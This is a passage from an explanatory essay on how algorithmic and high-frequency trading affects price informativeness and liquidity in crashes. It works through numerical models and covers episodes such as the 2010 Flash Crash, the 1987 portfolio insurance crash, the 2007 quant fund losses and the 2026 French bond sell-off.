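where *E* is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, *A* is total assets, *M* is the company's stock market value and *k* is the number of years ahead. Informativeness is *b* multiplied by the standard deviation of log(*M*/*A*). If *b* is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.5, informativeness is 0.02. A company whose market value is one standard deviation higher then goes on to earn two cents more per dollar of assets.

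The study covers 18 stock markets from 1993 to 2012. High-frequency trading began in 13 of them at different times between about 2003 and 2009, judging by sudden rises in order cancellations or falls in the size of trades. The other five, in mainland China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Singapore, had rules, taxes or fees that kept it out. After high-frequency trading arrived, prices became worse at predicting companies' earnings and investment. For earnings, the drop was small and statistically uncertain one year ahead, about half a standard deviation two years ahead, and 71% of a standard deviation five years ahead. Mutual funds also changed their active bets less from year to year, and there was weaker evidence that their portfolios became more like the market as a whole. Both changes would be expected if fund managers were doing less research.

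The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is hard to believe. At a two-year horizon, the estimated loss is 88% of average informativeness, which would mean that the arrival of fast traders nearly destroyed the market's ability to forecast earnings. Thirteen start dates within a few years of the 2008 crisis are limited evidence, although the results held up when Gider and colleagues tested for the effects of the crisis, the growth of index funds and changes in the mix of companies. Yan (2019), in a doctoral thesis at Duke University, similarly reports that more algorithmic trading made companies' investment less sensitive to their share prices, perhaps because managers had less to learn from those prices.

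Long-run trends look quite different. *Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?* (Bai, Philippon and Savov, 2016), the source of the measure, found that since 1960 the share prices of large US companies had become better predictors of earnings three to five years ahead. *Where Has All the Data Gone?* (Farboodi and co-authors) found that the improvement was concentrated in large, growing companies and that smaller ones had no comparable gain. The Grossman-Stiglitz argument suggests one reason. Reading a large company's accounts may cost a few times as much as reading a small one's, but an investor can trade hundreds of times as many dollars of its shares without moving the price much, so *c*/*G* is far lower for the large company.

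Algorithms might still have reduced research during those decades. Computers, databases and disclosure rules made research much cheaper, and prices might have improved even more without fast trading. But the trend makes a collapse of research unlikely, at least for the companies that make up most of the market's value. It is also hard to reconcile with Gider and colleagues' finding that the losses were, if anything, larger for large companies.

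### When cheap signals replace careful work

A program can discourage research without watching anyone's orders. Dugast and Foucault (2018), in *Data abundance and asset price informativeness*, start from the fact that careful analysis takes longer to produce than a crude signal, such as a count of negative words in a company's report. As crude signals get cheaper, more traders act on them and the price moves before the careful analyst has finished, which leaves the analyst less profit.

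Suppose a share trades at 100 dollars and is equally likely to turn out to be worth 110 or 90. Careful research costs 7 dollars per share traded and always reveals which value is correct. For simplicity, assume that trading on this research moves the price all the way to that value.

| How often the crude signal is right | Price after a favourable signal | Analyst's average profit per share, before costs | Does careful research pay? | Average gap between final price and value |
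|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 100 | 10.00 | Yes | 0 |
| 55% | 101 | 9.90 | Yes | 0 |
| 80% | 106 | 6.40 | No | 6.40 |
| 95% | 109 | 1.90 | No | 1.90 |

A signal that is right 80% of the time reduces the average gap between price and value on the first day from 10 to 6.40. But nobody does the careful research any more, so the remaining gap never closes. A very poor signal does no harm because it barely moves the price, and a very good one leaves little for research to find.

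Work on financial analysts supports this up to a point. In *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?*, Dessaint and co-authors found that new sources such as social media were associated with better short-term forecasts and worse long-term ones, as analysts shifted attention to what had become easy to study. *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Financial Markets More Informative?*, an article from the French business school HEC, argues that long-term information matters more for where capital goes, which would make this trade-off worrying.

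Newer AI could help traders use existing information or find new information. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) ran a simulation based on ten US shares and found that reinforcement-learning traders learned to exploit patterns in public data, which made prices less predictable and the market more liquid. As the number of these traders grew, the gains fell further short of what fully rational traders would have achieved, because each program's trial-and-error orders added noise to the prices from which the others were learning. The programs could learn only from public signals and prices and could not do research, so the improvement was in the use of existing information.

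Language models might lower the cost of research. If a model could do the fund's month of work on the accounts for $20,000 instead of $200,000, the research would be profitable even if programs took 93% of the trading profit. It might become worthwhile to study thousands of small companies that analysts now ignore. But rival funds could buy the same analysis for the same price, and then most of the profit would go to whichever traded first. The benefit would also depend heavily on the model's accuracy. A model that found the loss-making contract 80% of the time could be accurate enough to put careful analysts out of business, leaving nobody to find the contracts it missed.

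## Why liquidity disappears in extreme price moves

Most of the evidence that algorithms make trading cheaper comes from ordinary days. On those days market makers compete to quote, but in many electronic markets they have no obligation to keep quoting when prices move sharply. No firm was required to post prices in the E-mini S&P 500, the most heavily traded US share-index product, during the 2010 Flash Crash. Firms without such an obligation can withdraw liquidity in milliseconds, and their programs usually contain several rules for when to do so.

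### How a program stops quoting

Suppose a program quotes 99.99 and 100.01 for a share when a pension fund starts selling in bulk. The program keeps buying at its bid, so its inventory grows. To get rid of the shares it lowers both quotes, which makes its offer more attractive to buyers and its bid less attractive to sellers. A standard rule centres the quotes on

*m* − *a*σ²*q*

where *m* is the program's estimate of the share's value, σ is volatility, *q* is the number of shares it holds and *a* reflects how much the firm dislikes risk. Suppose that on a calm day this lowers the quotes by one cent for every 1,000 shares. A program holding 3,000 shares then quotes 99.96 and 99.98. If volatility doubles, σ² quadruples, and the same holding lowers the quotes by 12 cents, to 99.87 and 99.89, although nothing about the company has changed.

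Most programs also have a hard limit on how many shares they will hold. At 5,000 shares, for example, this one cancels its bid and only offers to sell. Such limits are small compared with what a large investor may want to sell, because it is expensive to stand ready to trade at every moment. In a model by Huang and Wang, cited in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), this expense leads market makers to take on too little risk to absorb a large, temporary imbalance. When a very large sell order arrives, the price has to fall until the remaining buyers think buying is worth the risk.

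Adverse selection gets worse at the same time. A market maker earns half the spread, *h*, from each ordinary customer. If better-informed traders know that the value is about to move by *L*, each of them costs the market maker *L* − *h*. When a fraction α of orders comes from informed traders, the market maker breaks even at

*h* = α*L*

On a quiet day, with 5% of orders informed and 20 cents at stake, *h* is one cent. If 40% of orders are informed and the stake is 50 cents, *h* is 20 cents. At that price many ordinary customers will wait. If half of them do, the informed share rises to 57% and *h* to 29 cents, which drives away more customers. The process can continue until no spread is wide enough to be profitable. A program can't observe the informed share, α, and has to infer it, for example from a long run of orders on one side. But a pension fund selling by a fixed rule produces the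 same run as an investor with very bad news.

A volatility trigger can turn a buyer into a seller. Suppose a firm lets a program risk $5,000 on a typical one-minute price move. If that move is 10 cents, the program may hold 50,000 shares. If the typical move grows to 40 cents, the limit drops to 12,500 shares, and a program that already holds 30,000 has to sell 17,500 into a falling market.

The last rule is to stop trading when the price data may be unreliable. When a price drops 10% in a minute, the cause may be real selling, a typing error or a broken data feed. The exchange may also cancel the trades afterwards. A program that bought at the low price and sold a related asset as a hedge would then be left with only the hedge, which could lose a lot of money. Waiting for a person to check is often safer.

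It makes sense for each firm to have its program cancel bids when volatility reaches a set level. But when one firm cancels its bids, the next sale lowers the price more, measured volatility rises, and other firms' programs reach their own triggers sooner. The first firm doesn't pay for its effect on the others, so its withdrawal is a systemic externality.

### How arbitrage carries a fall into other markets

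A price fall in one market usually spreads to others. If one investor's large sell order pushes S&P 500 futures down by 0.5%, arbitrage programs buy the futures and sell the matching index fund until the gap closes, perhaps with both down by 0.25%. Other programs buy the futures and sell shares of the 500 companies in the index, which lowers those prices too. Market makers in those shares also watch the futures and lower their bids before any of this selling reaches them.

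Arbitrage between the futures and share markets helps up to a point, because it gives a futures seller access to buyers in the share market who would never have traded futures. The price falls less than it would if the futures market had to absorb the whole order. But each market maker sees only that the share it trades is falling along with everything else, and cannot tell that the pressure comes from a single seller. Arbitrage also depends on reliable prices in both markets. If programs stop arbitraging because prices in one market appear unreliable, sellers in each market can reach only the buyers there.

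### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

All of these mechanisms seem to have operated during the Flash Crash. According to the joint report by the two US market regulators, which Kirilenko and colleagues quote at length, volatility was already high and liquidity was thinning that afternoon when a mutual fund group decided to hedge its shares by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The regulators did not name the seller, but press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

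| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The selling program starts |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts as the price falls rapidly |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini steadies and then begins to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 |
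| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back where it started |

The seller used an execution algorithm set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Over the previous three days, an average of about 5,900 contracts had traded per minute. At that rate the program would have sold around 530 a minute and taken well over two hours. It instead sold about 2,600 a minute until the pause, which implies that volume was roughly five times its usual level. Some of this volume came from intermediaries trading with one another, which added no lasting buyers. The program was designed as if higher volume meant the market could absorb more, so it sold faster even as the market became less able to absorb the sales.

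High-frequency firms, slower market makers, ordinary investors and arbitrageurs all bought at first during the 2010 Flash Crash. Kirilenko and colleagues used account-level records of every E-mini trade to compare how much investors wanted to sell with how much intermediaries would hold. While the price was falling, investors building large positions for the day sold about 34,000 more contracts than similar investors bought. The high-frequency firms together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Most of the rest went to traders the researchers call opportunistic, many of whom were probably arbitrageurs selling shares at the same time.

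Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency firms aggressively sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought earlier, trading against standing bids, and the price fell significantly further. They sold far fewer contracts than the 35,000 from the mutual funds, but nearly twice as many as all the buy orders left in the book at 2:45:28, which were less than 1% of that morning's level.

The Chicago exchange's safeguard then halted trading for five seconds. It applies when a chain of stop-loss orders would move the E-mini more than six index points. Stop-loss orders are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, so each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders could enter and cancel orders but not trade, and the market reopened with an auction. The price steadied immediately. This suggests that buyers were willing to return once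 the chain of sales had stopped, although a single episode can't show what would have happened without the pause.

The worst prices were in individual shares and exchange-traded funds, which kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Many of the trades at these prices came from retail customers whose stop-loss orders had been triggered. Shares in some funds sold at "stub quotes", the token bids that market makers post far below any realistic price when they don't want to trade. Madhavan found that the affected funds tended to be those whose trading was split across many exchanges. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that arbitrage between the E-mini and the largest S&P 500 fund may have broken down during the crash, which would have cut the seller off from buyers in the share market.

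### What the fast firms caused and what they amplified

The high-frequency firms did not start the fall. To see whether they made it worse by changing their behaviour, Kirilenko and colleagues related their trading in each second to recent price moves:

Δ*y*ₜ = α + φΔ*y*ₜ₋₁ + δ*y*ₜ₋₁ + Σβᵢ(Δ*p*ₜ₋ᵢ / 0.25) + εₜ

Here *y* is the number of contracts the group holds and *p* is the price, which moves in steps of 0.25 index points. The sum covers the current second and the previous 20. A positive β₀ means the group buys in the same second as the price rises and sells as it falls, while a negative β₀ means it does the opposite, as a traditional market maker does. On the three days before the crash, β₀ was positive for the 16 high-frequency accounts and negative for the slower market makers.

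The researchers then let every coefficient differ during the 13.5 minutes of the fall. For the high-frequency firms, only one price coefficient changed significantly, and the changes were not jointly significant. The slower market makers' pattern did change, and the regulators reported that fewer of them were active in parts of the crash.

High-frequency firms can do more harm in a crash even if they trade as they usually do. On the ordinary days, they accounted for about 34% of aggressive selling at the best bid, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before the bid dropped. Immediately after the drop, their share was 15%. They were very good at selling to buyers whose bids were about to become outdated, and they did much the same on 6 May. When there are plenty of bids at the next price down, this selling speeds up a fall of one price step, or about 0.025%, but when hardly any bids are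 left, each step leads quickly to the next.

The study's data contain only orders that traded, which is an important gap. A firm could cancel most of its standing bids while keeping the same relationship between its trades and the price, and the regression would not detect it. The regulators' account isn't fully independent confirmation, since it drew on an early version of the same research. There was also a dispute about how the seller traded. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the mutual funds' program never sent orders designed to trade immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of that kind. Still, the sale was so much larger than the fast firms' holdings that it is hard to blame them for the initial fall. The evidence fits the view that they provided a small amount of liquidity and then withdrew it when it was most needed.

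### A Treasury rally that nobody has explained

On 15 October 2014, prices rose violently in one of the most liquid markets in the world, US government bonds. US retail sales, published at 8:30 a.m. in New York, were slightly weaker than expected, and investors bought the bonds. Between 9:33 and 9:45, the yield on the 10-year bond dropped by 16 basis points and then rebounded. Bond prices move in the opposite direction to yields, so the price rose by very roughly 1.4% and then fell back. Over the whole day the yield moved within a range of 37 basis points. Its daily range had exceeded that only three times since 1998, each time after major policy news.

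Staff from five US agencies studied the trading records and found no single cause (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014*, 2015). Many leveraged funds were closing bets on higher interest rates, which helps to explain the strong reaction to the retail figures. But no type of trader changed its position much during the 12 minutes, so the closing of these bets doesn't explain the sudden rise and reversal. The staff also found no typing error or exceptionally large trade.

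The staff found that the market was already thin when the rise began. Fast firms trading their own money, which the staff call principal trading firms, normally supply most of the orders near the best price. In the hour after the retail figures came out, these firms sharply cut the size of those orders. Someone bought 3,000 futures contracts, with a face value of about $300 million, at 9:33:45 and then 2,100 contracts, worth about $210 million at face value, at 9:34:07. Orders of that size were common and did not move the price much themselves, but sellers did not fully replace the offers that these purchases used up.

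During the 12 minutes, the fast firms and the bank dealers protected themselves in different ways. The fast firms offered to trade smaller amounts but kept their spreads tight. The average spread in futures that day was 1.2 ticks, compared with about 1.05 on calm days, so the spread alone would have shown little wrong. Bank dealers quoted much wider spreads and at times offered few or no bonds for sale in the cash market. The total orders at the best three prices in that market fell sharply, and the fast firms' share of them rose to 80%.

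The staff could also look at individual algorithms. Some of the high-frequency firms' programs sold to buyers as the price rose and bought from sellers as it fell, which probably explains why the price moved without large gaps. An equally important group of programs bought aggressively as the price rose. Most of these purchases added to a position the program already had, which suggests that they were not mainly market makers replacing bonds they had just sold. The two groups' trades nearly cancelled out, so the firms' combined position hardly changed. Data on high-frequency trading as a whole would therefore not have shown that some programs dampened the move while others drove it.

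Two other oddities remain unexplained. A few firms cancelled a huge number of futures orders far from the market price, which briefly slowed the exchange's computers. Some programs adjust their trading to such delays, so the slowdown could have affected liquidity, but the staff could not establish that it did. Trades in which the same firm was on both sides reached about 15% of 10-year bond trading in the cash market as prices rose, probably because firms ran several algorithms that traded with each other by accident. The agencies made no finding on whether any of this was illegal.

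Large sell orders coming into view may have triggered the reversal. Futures traders could see only the ten best prices on each side of the order book. At about 9:39, the rising price brought some large sell orders, posted earlier, into that range, and the price turned at about the same time. Most of these orders never traded, so if they caused the reversal, the sight of them was enough to stop the rally.

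By most measures, the Treasury market was as liquid in 2015 as it had ever been, but the U.S. Department of the Treasury and the other agencies asked whether the improvement might also bring "rare but severe bouts of volatility". Their evidence does not settle the question, because they had detailed records for only one such day and a few ordinary ones.

### Programs and people in the Swiss franc

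The franc's jump three months later had an obvious cause. The Swiss National Bank had capped the franc's value against the euro, and at 9:30 GMT on 15 January 2015 it dropped the cap without warning. The franc rose by more than 30% within minutes. Much of that rise was price discovery, since the franc was worth more without the cap. The question is who helped the market find the new price.

*Judgement Day*, a Bank of England working paper (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2018), examines currency trading around the Swiss National Bank's removal of its cap on the franc in January 2015. It uses data from the trading platform EBS that show whether each order came from a person at a screen or from a program. The paper found that algorithmic traders withdrew liquidity and added volatility that carried no information, while human traders did the opposite. According to a summary on the Bank of England's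 staff blog (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2018), programs run by hedge funds and proprietary trading firms took more liquidity than they supplied on the day of the removal. Human traders supplied more than they took, even excluding the Swiss National Bank's own estimated trading. Spreads widened more where programs still supplied liquidity than where people did.

Before the announcement, orders from the hedge funds' and trading firms' programs accounted for almost a third of the lasting changes in the euro-franc rate. On the day, this contribution fell to nearly zero. Their share of trading dropped for only a few minutes, so inactivity can't fully explain this. Arbitrage failed too. Price gaps between the euro, the franc and the dollar became 100 times more frequent and on average 20 times larger, but no group traded more when they appeared, although every group had done so before the announcement.

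According to Finance Magnates, a trade publication, the Bank's paper attributes about 75% of the franc's rise in the first 20 minutes to banks' programs. Breedon and colleagues found that these programs also contributed to price moves that did not reflect new information, often while buying francs as the franc rose. The researchers suspect that banks that had sold options on the franc were hedging automatically. Such a bank needs more francs as the price rises, so its program buys at almost any price. The data show how an order reached the market but not who decided to place it. A person may have chosen the hedging policy months earlier, or a client may have told the bank to buy.

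People may have coped better because they could think about what the central bank would do next. A program built on data from the years of the cap had no example of anything like its removal. The published version of the study, *Judgment day* (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2023), adds that the Swiss National Bank at first stepped aside but later played an important part, more through signals than trades. A human dealer would have found those signals easier to interpret. This is only one episode, though, and the researchers found little sign that the programs' behaviour harmed trading in other currencies. They also think algorithms could become more varied as they go through more crises.

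### One share or many

Studies of single episodes can mislead because people tend to pick the ones that went badly. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, examined how high-frequency firms trade around extreme moves in general. On average, the firms supplied liquidity by absorbing other traders' imbalances, and there was little evidence that they caused the moves. But when several stocks made extreme moves at the same time, rather than one alone, the firms took more liquidity than they supplied.

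The part of this result about single stocks is disputed. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied crashes lasting 1.5 seconds in 74 Nasdaq stocks between 2008 and 2010, and described the fast firms' behaviour as ambiguous. On measures based on the balance of buying and selling, these firms made the crashes significantly worse, while slower traders helped prices recover. The findings may depend heavily on how researchers define a crash and over how many seconds they measure it.

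The difference between one stock and many is what the withdrawal mechanism would predict. Suppose a firm absorbs selling in *N* shares, with a position of *x* dollars in each. If each share has volatility σ and each pair has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the firm's profit is

*x*σ√(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)ρ)

With 100 positions of $1 million and a volatility of 2% over the time the firm expects to hold them, the results are:

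| Correlation between shares | Standard deviation of profit | Position per share that keeps it at $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.3 | $1.1 million | $180,000 |
| 0.8 | $1.8 million | $110,000 |
| 1 | $2 million | $100,000 |

A firm that can comfortably absorb $100 million of selling when the shares it buys move independently can absorb little more than a tenth of that when they fall together. If it already holds $100 million of shares when the correlation rises, it has to sell.

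Hedging also fails. A firm that buys one falling share can sell index futures to protect itself against a general decline, with little effect on their price. When all shares are falling, every firm wants the same hedge, and their sales push the index down further. If one share drops without news, the cause is probably a seller who traded clumsily, and buying it is likely to be profitable. When hundreds drop at once, the cause may be news that a trading program hasn't received, so buying is riskier.

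For tail risk, the crashes that matter are those that hit many shares at once. A pension fund with shares in 500 companies loses little if one of them crashes for a minute, but it can't diversify away a fall in all of them. Simultaneous falls also reduce the value of the collateral behind many loans, which can force leveraged funds to sell. Because these events are rare, they have little weight in an average over extreme moves. Suppose that fast firms absorb 100 contracts' worth of selling in each of 95 single-share crashes, but add 500 contracts' worth in each of five market-wide ones. They absorb an average of 70 per crash, even though they add to the selling in all five crashes that could threaten the financial system.

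## How correlated strategies turn one trader's selling into everyone's loss

When many shares fall together, leveraged funds may have to sell, and their sales lower the value of similar assets that other funds hold. The damage is greatest when trades are crowded, meaning that many traders hold similar positions and must sell to one another to exit. The traders who would normally buy the asset when it looks cheap already own too much of it.

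### Errors that don't average out

Most markets are somewhere between the two extremes of the earlier headline example, in which traders' mistakes were either all separate or all the same. Suppose each of *N* traders estimates a share's value with an error of variance σ², any two traders' errors have correlation ρ, and the price settles at the average estimate. The average combines *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, so the variance of the pricing error is

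[*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

As more traders join, (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* shrinks towards zero but ρσ² stays the same. That remainder is the correlation floor.

| Number of traders | Variance if ρ = 0 | Variance if ρ = 0.1 | Variance if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² |
| 10 | 0.10σ² | 0.19σ² | 0.37σ² |
| 100 | 0.01σ² | 0.11σ² | 0.31σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.001σ² | 0.10σ² | 0.30σ² |

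If each trader is typically wrong by a dollar, the average of 100 independent traders is typically wrong by 10 cents. If the traders' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is typically wrong by 55 cents, which is about as accurate as the average of three independent traders. Adding another 900 traders with the same correlation would barely reduce that error.

The floor applies only to shared errors. When programs all buy because the news is good, their agreement moves the price to the asset's value sooner. The formula also gives every trader equal weight, whereas in practice an investor who spots the mistake can trade against it. But that investor needs enough capital to outlast the other traders, and capital is hard to come by when prices are falling and lenders are nervous. Shared language models could raise ρ among real trading programs, though how large it is remains a separate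 question.

### When a fall causes more selling

Once the price has started to fall, forced sales can take it much further. Suppose each 1% fall triggers selling that lowers the price by another *k*%. An initial fall of 2% causes a further 2*k*%, which causes a further 2*k*²%, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is

2(1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = 2/(1 − *k*)%

| | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
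| Initial fall | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| First round of forced sales | 1.00% | 1.60% |
| Second round | 0.50% | 1.28% |
| Third round | 0.25% | 1.02% |
| All later rounds | 0.25% | 4.10% |
| Total | 4% | 10% |

*k* is the amount of selling that a 1% fall triggers, multiplied by the price impact of that selling. If a 1% fall makes funds sell $500 million and each $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 1%, *k* is 0.5. Funds that buy after a fall reduce *k*, so a market with equal numbers of both kinds may have almost no feedback. If every fund follows the same selling rule, doubling the money in the strategy doubles *k*. When *k* rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the total fall that follows an initial 2% drop grows from 3.3% to 10%. When *k* is 1, each fall causes another of the same size, and the price keeps falling.

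In a real market, *k* changes as the price moves. It drops when the price gets low enough to attract buyers with cash, and rises when market makers cancel their bids.

Borrowing makes many of these sales compulsory. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2009), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, modelled traders who need loans to absorb other people's selling. Lenders demand margin, the part of a position that the trader must pay for with its own money. With capital *W* and a margin rate *m*, the largest position a trader can hold is *W*/*m*. A fund with $10 million of capital and a 10% margin can therefore hold $100 million of bonds. If it does and the bonds fall by 2%, it is left with $8 million of capital and $98 million of bonds.

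| Margin after the fall | Largest position allowed | Bonds the fund must sell |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80 million | $18 million |
| 12.5% | $64 million | $34 million |
| 16% | $50 million | $48 million |

The loss alone forces the fund to sell almost a fifth of its bonds. If the lender also raises the margin to 16%, the fund must sell nearly half. Those sales lower the price and make it more volatile, which gives lenders a reason to raise margins again. Other funds go through the same steps.

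This loop depends on what lenders know. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, lenders who can't tell whether a price has fallen because of bad news or temporary selling raise margins when prices swing. If they knew the price had fallen below the asset's value, they could safely lower margins, since the price would probably recover, and the lower margins would dampen the fall. In the model, trouble also spreads between unrelated markets because the same traders supply liquidity in several of them, so a loss in one leaves less capital for the others.

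### The cost a seller doesn't count

Suppose ten funds each hold $1 billion of the same asset, and each $1 billion of sales lowers its price by 1%. One fund sells $100 million, which lowers the price by 0.1%. The seller loses about $50,000 on what it sells, because the price slips as it trades, and $900,000 on what it keeps. The other nine funds lose $9 million in total, and their losses may trigger margin calls and risk limits. The seller has no reason to take any of these effects on the other funds into account.

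When a price falls, buyers gain what sellers give up, so losses to other holders don't necessarily make society worse off, and economists don't usually treat an ordinary price change as a market failure. The systemic externality arises when the lower price forces someone else to act. A second fund may have to sell a good asset to a buyer who understands it less well, or a bank may stop lending to sound companies because its collateral has lost value, and a bargain hunter's later gain doesn't reverse either harm.

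A fund could prevent some of this by borrowing less in good times, but it alone would give up the extra return, while most of the benefit would go to the other nine funds. Being able to buy cheaply in a crisis does give a fund a reason to keep spare cash. But it may earn less than its rivals for ten years before a crisis comes, and few clients would wait that long.

Stein (2009), in *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency*, made this argument about borrowing and added that a fund often can't see how many others hold the same position. Suppose a share is underpriced and $1 billion of buying would correct it. Each fund expects ten funds to take part, so it buys $100 million. If twenty take part, they buy $2 billion and push the price too high.

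Whether a crowd of traders pushes a share's price past its value depends on their strategy. A fund with its own estimate of the value can stop buying once the price passes it. A trend-following, or momentum, fund has no such estimate, so it treats the overshoot as another reason to buy. The traders in Stein's model can be fully rational and still drive the price away from value, because they can't tell from the price how many others are making the same trade.

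### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Many pension funds at the time used portfolio insurance, a rule for selling shares as the market fell to keep the fund's value above a chosen floor. In a simple version, a fund worth $100 million sets a floor of $75 million and keeps three times the $25 million difference, or $75 million, in shares. If shares fall by 10%, the fund is worth $92.5 million and the rule allows it only $52.5 million of shares. The fund still has $67.5 million of shares, so it sells $15 million.

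For a single fund this is sensible, because someone will probably buy $15 million of shares at close to the current price. But the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, which investigated the crash, estimated in its 1988 report that portfolio insurance covered $60–90 billion of assets. Typical formulas called for selling 20% of the shares after a 10% fall, which meant total sales of at least $12 billion. The market had fallen about 10% in the three days before the crash, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. They began Monday with a large backlog, and some other traders guessed this and sold first. That day the insurers sold roughly $2 billion in shares and about $4 billion in index futures, which was over 40% of futures volume excluding pit traders' own dealing.

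Portfolio insurance probably made the crash worse, but how much worse depends on how far its sales lowered prices. With $60 billion insured, the formulas implied $1.2 billion of sales for each 1% fall. If each billion sold lowered prices by 0.1%, *k* was 0.12 and the selling made the initial fall only 14% larger. If each billion lowered prices by 0.5%, *k* was 0.6 and the fall was two and a half times as large. Nobody knows how much each billion lowered prices that day, because many potential buyers had gone.

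There is also evidence that portfolio insurance wasn't the only cause. The economist Richard Roll found that 19 of 23 national stock markets fell by more than 20% that October, including many with little or no portfolio insurance, and the US fall was among the smaller ones. The $6 billion of sales was also only about 0.2% of the value of all US shares. Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, offered an explanation of how such a small amount could matter. If other investors don't know that sales come from a hedging formula, they may infer that the sellers have bad news and lower their own estimates of what shares are worth. Leland had helped to invent portfolio insurance, so he had an interest in the answer, but this explanation still gives portfolio insurance a role in the crash. It implies that the same sales would have done much less harm if the insurers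 had announced them in advance.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, many computer-driven share funds suffered their worst losses ever while the market looked fairly normal. These were market-neutral funds, which buy shares that a model ranks as cheap and sell borrowed shares that it ranks as expensive, in equal amounts. A rise or fall in the market hardly affects such a fund. But when a fund closes its positions, it sells the cheap shares, which lowers their price, and buys back the expensive ones, which raises theirs. Other funds with similar models then lose money on both the shares they own and the shares they have borrowed and sold.

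The funds' holdings were secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. It bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold those that had done better. The strategy lost 1.2% on 7 August, 2.8% on 8 August and 2.9% on 9 August, although the S&P 500 rose on the first two days. On 10 August it gained 5.9%. With $4 of shares bought and $4 sold short for each $1 of capital, which Khandani and Lo thought plausible, a fund would have lost about 27% of its capital over the first three days.

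They concluded that at least one large fund or bank trading desk had probably liquidated its portfolio in a hurry, perhaps because losses on mortgage investments had led to a margin call. Other funds then hit their own loss limits and sold too. The quick rebound supports this, because shares that had fallen on bad news about the companies would have had no reason to recover together on the Friday. Funds that held on recovered most of their losses, but those that sold on Thursday did not.

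The strategy had become crowded over several years. In the simulation, its average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007 as more money was invested in trading the same patterns. A fund could keep its returns up only by borrowing more. Competition had therefore reduced profits by making prices more accurate on ordinary days, and it had also made the funds more likely to have to sell together.

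Simulated returns can't show which fund sold first or prove that it faced a margin call. Khandani and Lo's later study (2011) found signs in transaction records that funds had been reducing positions since July. It also found that a simulated market-making strategy lost money that week, and suggested that market makers began withdrawing capital on 8 August, when the funds needed someone to trade with.

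### French government bonds in 2026

Leveraged investors with similar positions also amplified a fall in French government bonds in autumn 2026. Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund trade unwinds amplify French bond market rout*, which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes hedge funds that had bet on the gap between French bond yields and the rates on interest-rate swaps, which are contracts to exchange fixed interest payments for floating ones. A fund that buys a bond and pays the fixed rate on a swap is protected against a general rise in interest rates, but loses money if French yields rise by more than swap rates. If the gap widens by 0.2 percentage points, a ten-year bond loses about 1.6% relative to the swap. A fund with positions worth ten times its capital would lose about 16% of that capital.

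French bonds fell heavily on 1 October after the country's fiscal watchdog criticised the government's budget proposals as too optimistic. Funds rushed to cut their positions as losses grew. The next day the gap between French and German ten-year yields reached 154 basis points, its widest since 2011. Marion Le Morhedec, a chief investment officer at Fidelity International, estimated that hedge funds could account for around half of the recent moves in that gap. If that half came entirely from funds selling in response to the fall, *k* was about 0.5. But this is one manager's estimate, and some of the funds were presumably reacting to the budget news itself, which is price discovery.

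The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), drawing on market intelligence, likewise concluded that hedge funds' deleveraging had contributed to the rise in French yields. It found only limited spillovers to other markets, including UK government bonds. The borrowing loop doesn't seem to have developed either. Many of these funds finance their positions through repo, which is short-term borrowing with bonds as collateral, and Hedgeweek's *French repo market remains stable despite hedge fund bond sell-off* reported that France's short-term funding markets stayed largely stable. The selling therefore looks more like an effort to cut risk after losses than a response to lenders demanding their money back.

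It could have been worse. Earlier in the year, France's central bank had warned that a few participants dominated repo trading, that loans were very short, and that margin calls could intensify a shock (Banque de France, 2026). The European Central Bank (ECB) was worried about basis trades, which exploit small price differences between bonds and futures. Hedgeweek's *ECB flags hedge fund leverage as potential threat to European bond market* reports that funds often held positions in these trades worth about 25 times their capital. At that leverage, $4 of capital supports $100 of bonds. If the position loses 1%, the remaining $3 supports only $75, so the fund has to sell about a quarter of its bonds.

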